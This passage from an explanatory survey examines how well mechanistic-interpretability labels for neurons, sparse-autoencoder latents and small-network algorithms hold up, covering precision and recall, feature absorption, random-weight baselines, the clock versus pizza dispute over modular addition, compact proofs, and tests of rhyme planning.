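A description can fit inputs that don't activate the component or miss inputs that do, so researchers often measure both precision and recall. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the component. Recall is the share of inputs activating the component that fit the description. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only if both are high.

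Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, simulated a neuron that is active on 5% of images and a description that fits only 0.1% of them. Out of 10,000 images, the expected numbers are:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Description fits | 9 | 1 |
| Description doesn't fit | 491 | 9,499 |

Precision is 90%, since the neuron is active on 9 of the 10 images that fit the description, but recall is only 1.8%, since the neuron is active on 500 images in total. If those nine images activate the neuron most, someone who looks only at the top nine will think the description is perfect. Accuracy would not reveal the problem either. The description makes the right prediction for 9,508 of the 10,000 images, mainly because the neuron is usually inactive and the description rarely fits.

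### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

The top examples also depend on which dataset a researcher uses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at neurons in BERT's last layer using four sources of text: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. On the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, they were about historical events and began with a date. On the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

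Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons, but for only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to have something in common. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so each has its own cluster of sentences at the far end. A few directions tracked the same word in more than one dataset. But a clear pattern in the top examples from one dataset is weak evidence that a neuron detects anything in particular, and a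 label based on it applies at best only to that dataset.

### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated the procedure and applied it to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron from its top examples, then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations. Each description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

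According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the high-scoring neurons were "not very interesting". Scores improved when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its descriptions, though people still wrote better ones. OpenAI also warned that the descriptions covered what activates a neuron but not its effects, and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

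Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the highest-scoring of these descriptions. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and the researchers sampled 300 of them. For each neuron, they generated sentences containing words that fit the description and searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron.

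Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The descriptions did carry information about their neurons, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 score of zero. The test counted any activation above zero as active, so a description that was right about strong activations could lose recall because of weak ones that hardly matter.

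GPT-4's own scores could be high because they came from only ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagined a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is half wrong, but the error appears only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share p of all texts contain it, the chance of this is

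1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With one such text in every 1,000, the chance is about 0.5%, so the wrong description would almost always get a perfect score.

Vague descriptions are harder to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". A description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't specify whether pasta counts, so it is unclear which activations would contradict it.

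Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions might suggest. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, which together covered 27% of the descriptions.

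On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random neurons, though they did better than random on numbers. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had much larger effects on every task, so better neurons existed. However, the team found no task where changing a single neuron changed the behaviour as expected, which suggests that single neurons are often too small a unit for this kind of label.

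Even the best descriptions were therefore only partly right about when neurons are active. The causal result means that OpenAI's descriptions are a poor guide to which neurons to edit, although it doesn't contradict them as originally worded, because they didn't cover the neurons' effects.

### Latents with gaps

Researchers hoped that latents from sparse autoencoders would be easier to describe than neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that descriptions of latents scored higher than descriptions of the alternatives it tested. Scores were significantly lower on random text alone than on a mixture of random text and the most active examples, but latents still scored higher than the alternatives.

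In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents in Gemma-2-2B that seem to detect a word's first letter. One latent appeared to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word. Top examples are unlikely to reveal this kind of flaw.

A different latent, which responded to the word "short", supplied the "starts with S" information instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but it was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Removing this latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but when the team first took out its "starts with S" part, removing the rest had no significant effect.

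Chanin and colleagues called this "feature absorption" and showed that it follows from how autoencoders learn. Training rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding activations with as little latent activity as possible. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and every latent's direction has length 1. Two separate latents need an activation of 1 each to represent the word "short", for a total of 2. One merged latent that points halfway between the two directions needs only √2, about 1.41. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favours the merged latent.

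The same thing happened in an artificial dataset with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature did not activate whenever the more specific one was present.

The team found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. The "starts with S" label therefore holds only for words that no other latent has absorbed, and the top examples don't show which words those are. A latent labelled as detecting deception could have similar gaps, which would matter if a safety assessment treated its inactivity as evidence that the model was not being deceptive.

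### Good descriptions of random networks

Even an accurate description may reveal little about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions for 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used them to judge whether marked words in a text activated the latent.

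The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the 6.9-billion-parameter model but differed more in the smallest models. As a control, the team gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance.

This control suggests that random networks do so well because they still represent a given word consistently. A latent can therefore respond to that word, and a description such as "the word 'because'" will be correct. In every layer of the random networks, latents tended to be active on only one or a few words. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as would be expected if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues concluded that a high average description score doesn't show that latents reflect learned computation, but they did not conclude that latents from trained models are meaningless.

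*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this argument to other methods. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The 2025 paper reports a similar demonstration on a version of BERT with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether film-review sentences were positive or negative, and a probe could predict the sentiment with some success.

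The proposed remedy is to repeat each analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, then check whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the measured effects. Researchers can also randomise a single part of the network to find where a pattern appears, or use a partly trained copy to find when it appears. Passing such a test is only a minimum requirement, because incompatible explanations can still fit the trained network equally well.

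For machine-written descriptions, the comparison tests whether a pattern depends on training. It would not have detected the gap at "short", which comes from how the autoencoder learns.

### Faithfulness, stability and current scores

Yan and colleagues worked out how much data a description needs. They studied methods that choose a neuron's description from a fixed list by comparing its activations with each concept on a set of images. If the measure is accuracy, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by at most

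√( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )

where m is the number of concepts on the list and n is the number of images. With 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, the margin is about 2.3 percentage points for 10,000 images but 23 points for 100 images. A longer list needs more data, because it gives more concepts a chance to match by luck. For measures such as precision and recall, only some of the images count towards n, so rare concepts can need far more data.

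To check how stable the labels were, the team drew 100 random samples from the original images, ran the labelling method on each, and kept enough of the most common answers to cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. In the image model ResNet-50, a method that uses images with marked objects gave fairly stable and concrete labels. Another method, based on a model trained on images and captions, gave more varied and abstract labels, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

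This test can expose a label that depends on a few images. But all the samples come from the same dataset, so it would miss a case like BERT's neuron 221, whose apparent meaning changed only when the researchers switched to a different kind of text. The statistical guarantee for the set of labels also holds only if the right concept is on the list and clearly fits better than the others.

Current scoring methods for language models often turn the prediction into a yes-or-no question. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. A language model writes a description of a latent, then predicts which new texts will activate it, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

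*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a similar score to compare ordinary models with one that limits how many neurons can be active at once. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o mini wrote a description and used it to classify ten texts that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. The sparse model scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons and 0.605 for one with the same prediction error. Guessing would score 0.5. The way a model is built therefore strongly affects how easily its neurons can be described.

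The score of 0.866 looks better than it would in normal use because the test texts are split evenly between active and inactive. Suppose a description is right about 86.6% of both kinds of text, and the neuron is active on 1% of all texts. Out of 10,000 texts, the description would correctly flag about 87 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag about 1,327 inactive ones, for a precision of only 6%. The ten active texts also favour strong activations, so the score is less informative about weak ones.

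### Curve detectors

The evidence is much stronger for the label given to a group of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that these neurons detect curves, each at a different angle, and gave seven arguments for this. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then studied ten of the neurons in detail in *Curve Detectors* (2020) and examined how the network builds them in *Curve Circuits* (2021).

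| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Generate images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible | The images were curves, even when the method rewarded variety |
| Examine photographs at many levels of activation | The strongest activations came from curves, and weaker ones from flatter or badly angled curves |
| Draw artificial shapes | The neurons responded to curves of many sizes and colours, and less to sharp angles |
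| Rotate photographs | As one neuron's activation fell, that of the neuron for the next angle rose |
| Read the incoming weights | Detectors for lines and simpler curves excite the neuron along the shape of a curve |
| Read the outgoing weights | Later neurons use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and 3D shapes |
| Build a replacement by hand | Artificial neurons approximated the real ones on curves of many sizes and angles |

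These tests could fail for different reasons. Many of the photographs that most activated one neuron showed clocks, so top examples alone could have suggested that it was a clock detector. Drawings of plain curves ruled out that label. Drawings of angles served as a matched control because an angle can point the same way as a curve without being round. The hand-built replacement tested whether the researchers understood the computation well enough to reproduce it, which description scores do not measure.

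The team also examined photographs from across the neuron's activation range, not just the top examples. One researcher sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the neuron's activations, using categories that included imperfect curves and curves facing the wrong way. When the neuron was strongly active, the photograph reliably contained a curve.

Recall remained uncertain even here. Most photographs that the researcher classified as curves seemed to produce weak activations or none. The team didn't publish a precision-recall curve, because strong activations are so rare that labelling errors among the other photographs would dominate it. Instead, they weighted each case by how active the neuron was, and found that curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the weighted total. They attributed the rest to labelling mistakes or noise, and closer inspection revealed faint curves in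 many of the photographs labelled as unrelated. Tiny changes to a drawing also sometimes caused large changes in the neurons' activations.

The claim that the neurons detect curves has survived. The claim that they cover every angle needs qualification, because the ten neurons leave gaps that neurons responding to curves at two angles help to fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same model and found that some neurons nobody had been able to interpret also help represent understandable features. The model therefore probably uses more than these ten neurons to detect curves.

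Curve neurons are unusually easy to test because researchers can draw curves at any size or angle, and the neurons are only a few layers from the image. Researchers have no equally simple way to vary "the meaning of a song". The work on these ten neurons also took months, although the team said they had understood the basics at first glance and expected to finish in a week.

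## Do descriptions of whole algorithms hold up in small networks?

Researchers can examine a small network trained on arithmetic far more completely than they can an image classifier or a language model. Such a network may have only one hidden layer and fewer than 15,000 possible inputs, so researchers can run it on every input. They also already understand the mathematics of the task. If labels failed only because large models are hard to examine, descriptions of these small networks should hold up.

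### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, which mathematicians write as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs early on, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data to learn to add the others. The team concluded that it adds in three steps:

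1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113.
2. It combines the two angles using the identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer, and adds up the scores for several frequencies.

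On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The cosine of the sum is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, but its neighbours, 0 and 2, each get 0.87. Adding a second frequency, k = 5, widens the gap, because it also gives 1 a score of 1 but gives 0 and 2 a score of −0.87. The totals are then 2 for the right answer and 0 for each neighbour.

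The trained network used five frequencies. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and the loss fell when the team replaced the logits with the formula's values. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Few of the labels for language models have such strong support. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described these identities as the algorithm that such networks learn.

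### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. Both represented the numbers as points on circles. The team thought the standard network added the numbers' angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, and called this the clock algorithm. It requires multiplying values from a by values from b, which attention can do if its weights vary with the input. The team proposed that the network with constant attention used a different method, the pizza algorithm.

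The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. This fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints for 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 are both at the centre, although the answers differ. The two algorithms therefore give different scores:

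clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

With k = 1, the extra factor is 0.97 for 7 + 6 and 0.26 for 10 + 3, even though both sums equal 1 modulo 12. For 10 + 4 it is zero. Using several circles with different frequencies can make up for a small or zero factor, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

In the network with constant attention, the team isolated three circles and compared the formulas on each. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. In the standard network, the right answer's logit depended much less on the distance between a and b. The clock formula's score shows that a formula for the wrong algorithm can explain most of a network's output if it resembles the right one. The 95% from Nanda and colleagues would therefore be stronger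 evidence alongside a rival formula's score.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention between these two extremes. Networks with weak attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, while those with strong attention tended to learn the clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Some networks may have used both algorithms, with different circles for each. The number representations met the team's strict definition of a circle in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team did not explain in detail. The trigonometric description therefore applies to only some of the networks that learn the task.

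### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a more general algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, to add 10 and 3 modulo 12, note that 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either 3 or 4. The only number from 0 to 11 that does the same is 1, so that is the answer. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use each frequency to narrow the answer to a set of numbers close together on that frequency's circle. Several frequencies together leave only one answer.

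The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The team found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. They compare clocks and pizzas to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

This theory is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' measurements, but it doesn't replace their distinction between the two algorithms. A description broad enough to cover both doesn't predict which networks will give lower scores when a and b are far apart.

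Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock algorithm doesn't occur in practice. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. For one frequency in each, they examined the total input to every neuron that used that frequency, across all pairs of numbers. If attention had already added the angles, these inputs should have formed a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as expected if the network had added the two points instead. The clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, supposedly a sign of the pizza algorithm. The team then compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that both kinds of network use the same algorithm.

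The two teams measured different stages of the computation. Zhong and colleagues deliberately classified networks by their outputs instead of their exact circuits. A network could begin with midpoints and still produce scores that depend little on distance, if later steps removed most of the extra factor. But the clock label also includes the claim that attention adds the angles, which seems to be wrong for the network that Zhong and colleagues used as an example, so this part of the label counts as relabelled. Nanda and colleagues had claimed only that the attention and neuron layers together combine the angles, so a disc at the input to the neurons doesn't refute their description.

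### Shuffling cards

Modular addition forms a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The six ways of shuffling three cards also form a group. If the cards start as A B C, swapping the first two gives B A C, and then swapping the last two gives B C A. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C A B, so order matters, unlike in addition.

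In group composition, a network receives two operations and must output the single operation that has the same effect as performing one after the other. In the main experiments, the operations were the 120 possible shuffles of five cards, which form 14,400 pairs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this with representation theory, which assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for the two shuffles, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With the simplest matrices for shuffles, the trace counts the cards that are in the same place in the combined shuffle and the possible answer. If the right answer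 is B C A, it scores 3 and every other arrangement scores 0 or 1. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 · cos(w(a + b − c)), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and architecture but reached a different conclusion. They argued that the network sorts shuffles into sets called cosets. The shuffles that leave card A in place form a smaller group, or subgroup, and its cosets divide all the shuffles according to where A ends up. To check whether A ends up third, a neuron can add two numbers:

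- The first is 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the first shuffle puts A in first, second or third place.
- The second uses the same code with the sign reversed, for whichever position the second shuffle moves into third place.

The sum is zero only if A ends up third. In the example above, the first swap puts A in second place and the second swap moves the second card to third, so both numbers are 0. A nonzero sum rules out every answer with A in third place. A neuron here outputs only positive sums, so another neuron with the signs reversed responds to the negative ones. With enough of these checks, only one answer remains.

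### The evidence for matrices and cosets

These accounts are hard to tell apart by looking at the network's outputs, because the more of these cosets a candidate shares with the right answer, the more cards the two have in the same place, and the trace counts those matching cards.

Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and that removing the rest left the loss unchanged. When they removed the part of the neurons' activations that carried the product of the matrices in the main representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Stander and colleagues argued that most of this evidence was equally consistent with the network using cosets.

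The neurons themselves gave better evidence. Across 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six cards, Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across all shuffles. Most of these hardly varied within a coset, which the matrix account doesn't predict. The outgoing weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was close to zero for neurons that used different subgroups of the same type, even though these often shared a representation. The team found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest representation, which records whether a shuffle consists of an even or odd number of swaps.

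Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons fit together. The neurons' weights come from a small set of vectors that each matrix rearranges. For three cards, these vectors could be the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each shuffle rotates or reflects the triangle so that every corner lands where a corner was. The matrices for these movements are a representation, and the shuffles that send a given corner to the same place form a coset.

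This account also explains why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors. The common representation needs only five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies a similar question theoretically, covering both which representations training selects and how it organises the matrices within each one.

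Wu and colleagues then checked whether Stander and colleagues' interventions supported the coset account by repeating them on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups that could divide it into useful cosets, so these networks must use another algorithm.

| Intervention | Accuracy, five cards | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
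| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the representations of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Let neurons output the size of negative sums too | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also lowered the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues had counted this drop as evidence for cosets because the matrix account doesn't predict it, but it occurred in networks that can't use cosets. The interventions could have ruled out a wrong account, but passing results are only weak evidence for the coset account.

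Both teams could inspect every weight and test every input, so the network's size did not cause their dispute. Two different descriptions of a network can both predict its outputs well and pass ablation tests, and this can happen in language models too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites this dispute as a reason to audit the field's findings.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

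Wu and colleagues also used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced this approach on small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to measure how accurate and how simple an explanation is. A good explanation should allow a proof that needs less computation than testing every input but still guarantees nearly the network's true accuracy.

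The proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the smallest margin by which it prefers each right answer to the alternatives.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's logits could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

Suppose the idealised network scores the right answer at least 10 above any other, and the real network's margin could be at most 4 smaller. The real network must then be right. If its margin could be 12 smaller, the proof can't count that input as correct, even if the network answers it correctly. The guarantee therefore stays true when the explanation is wrong, though it may be weaker.

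Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. All of them were actually 100% accurate.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Unified explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not given |

The guarantees averaged 50.4% but varied sharply between networks. The unified explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and nothing for about half. The team inspected the failures and found that many did not fit the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the required pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks where the team identified no such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that Chughtai, Stander and their colleagues had described, so the proofs revealed gaps that the earlier tests had missed.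 The two original descriptions of the whole algorithm are relabelled for roughly half the networks, and the other networks still lack a complete explanation.

The coset account describes the neurons correctly even though its guarantee was 0%, so a weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is false. Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn the informal account into a proof, and they acknowledged that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh.

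A strong guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one, since a different explanation might lead to an equally good proof. The guarantee also covers only the property the researchers chose to prove, here the share of right answers on a fixed set of inputs. These networks are small enough to test on every input in about two seconds, so the guarantee would be more useful for models with too many inputs to test. However, "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies a major obstacle even in one-layer transformers, where small errors that the explanation doesn't account for add up and weaken the guarantee.

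## Do labels carry over to new prompts, models and training stages?

Researchers can test a language model, unlike a small arithmetic network, on only a sample of prompts, and they usually test one model at the end of its training. A label that fits those prompts may not hold for other prompts, other models, or the same model after more training. For example, classifiers based on hallucination neurons did only slightly better than guessing, on average, in new domains.

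### Moving a computation to another prompt

Suppose a researcher labels an attention head as the part of a model that selects addition. If the label is right, copying the head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem should make the model add. Quirke looked for heads like this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral). The prompts came from five families of simple computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Each family included contrasting tasks, such as adding hours to a time and subtracting them.

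Quirke tested for four properties, which form a ladder of increasingly strong evidence:

1. Necessity: removing the head makes the right answer less likely, mainly in one family of prompts.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier can read the type of task from the head's activation.
3. Same-prompt repair: putting the head's normal activation back into the same prompt undoes the damage from removing it.
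4. Cross-prompt transfer: copying the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the original one.

Repairing a head on the same prompt restores all the information it carried, so the repair can't show which part mattered. Transfer to a new prompt is a harder test because that prompt requires something different.

Qwen's clock-time problems looked like a promising case. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, so its probability typically fell to about 15% of its original value. The largest drop in any other problem family was 0.486. Quirke then removed only the leading head, 0.0. Restoring its activation on the words of the question repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it on the answer repaired only 6%. The head therefore seemed to matter while the model was processing the question, as a head that selects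 the operation should.

Quirke next copied the head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. The log-probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. As a control, the activation was copied between two problems that asked for the same operation. The log-probability of the source problem's answer then rose by 1.338, making it about 3.8 times as likely. Impossible answers also became more likely. The head therefore seems to carry general information about the question rather than the choice of operation.

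In other cases, the copied activation did almost nothing:

| Model and prompts | Head | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in log-probability of the source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |

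All five heads passed the tests for necessity, decodability and repair. Decodability was the least informative test, because random heads from the same layers separated the prompt families at least as well.

The label "arithmetic head" seems too narrow for head 23.12 in Qwen, even before a transfer test, because the head appears to support the answer the model is about to give, whatever the problem. It accounted for most of the effect of the heads that Quirke selected for arithmetic, and restoring it on the answer repaired all the damage from removing it. But when Quirke had the model write out its answers, removing the head spoiled 9.2% of the arithmetic answers and 10.0% of those in another family of problems.

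The study has important gaps. Quirke ran the full transfer test, with matched controls, in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family. Each family had just 25 prompts, and many results for heads lack confidence intervals. The operation might also be represented in MLPs, or across several components together.

The transfer tests may also have missed a head that does select the operation, because each prompt already specified one. In one check, Quirke added a function vector to Qwen's activations. Success on comparison tasks rose from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task.

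For a second check, Quirke trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract, starting from three sets of random weights. One of these models developed a compact representation of the operation. Changing that representation made the model switch operations 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random change. This shows that an intervention can override an explicit instruction, but the representation was in the residual stream of a toy model rather than an attention head of a large one.

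Quirke also tried longer problems of the form (a ± b) × c. A direction in Qwen's residual stream clearly distinguished problems that began with addition from those that began with subtraction. Adding this direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, so the true success rate is probably below 11%. These results support labels such as "needed for processing questions about time" but not "selects addition", though some part of the model may still do this.

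### Planning a rhyme at the line break

A label can also fail to carry over from one model to another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues argued that the model planned this line, choosing "rabbit" at the line break and then writing a line that led up to it, rather than improvising by writing most of the line and then finding a word that rhymed.

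The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and reproduces the outputs of a model's MLPs from a large set of latents. Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the change affected earlier words as well as the rhyme. When they suppressed both words and added a latent for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding a latent for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

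This is unusually direct evidence for a label, but the team found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems and didn't report how strong their interventions were. Haiku is also proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried similar interventions on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin separated three parts of the original result: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and latents for the planned word are active there. The first part alone isn't enough to show planning, because an intervention that works only just before the rhyme may be forcing a word into the output.

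The main test used poems that stopped just before the final word, such as one ending "She wandered in the dark about, And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed latents for the natural rhyme ("out") and added one for another word ("around"), at one position at a time. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention worked at exactly one position. That position was the last token of the prompt in six cases and the token before it in the other, never the line break. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two cases, where the added word reached probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. In the other five, the added word's probability never exceeded 0.01.

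Random latents also tended to have their largest effect at the last token, though that effect was far weaker than in the two successful cases. The single effective position therefore mostly reflects where an intervention can most easily affect the output. Jacopin also classified every active latent at the line breaks and found that latents pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line.

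These prompts left the model almost nothing to plan, so Jacopin ran another test in which the poem stopped at the line break and the model wrote the whole last line. In Gemma 2 2B, adding "around" at the line break made it the first word of 703 of 720 lines. The rhyme stayed much the same, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." The number of lines that rhymed with "around" rose from 21 to 38, but excluding lines that ended in "around" itself, it rose only from 17 to 23, which could easily be chance.

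All these interventions depended on finding the right latents, so Jacopin finished with a test that didn't use latents. It used pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line. Replacing the model's whole state at the line break with its state from the other poem produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This difference could again be due to chance. Only Gemma rhymed reliably enough for this test.

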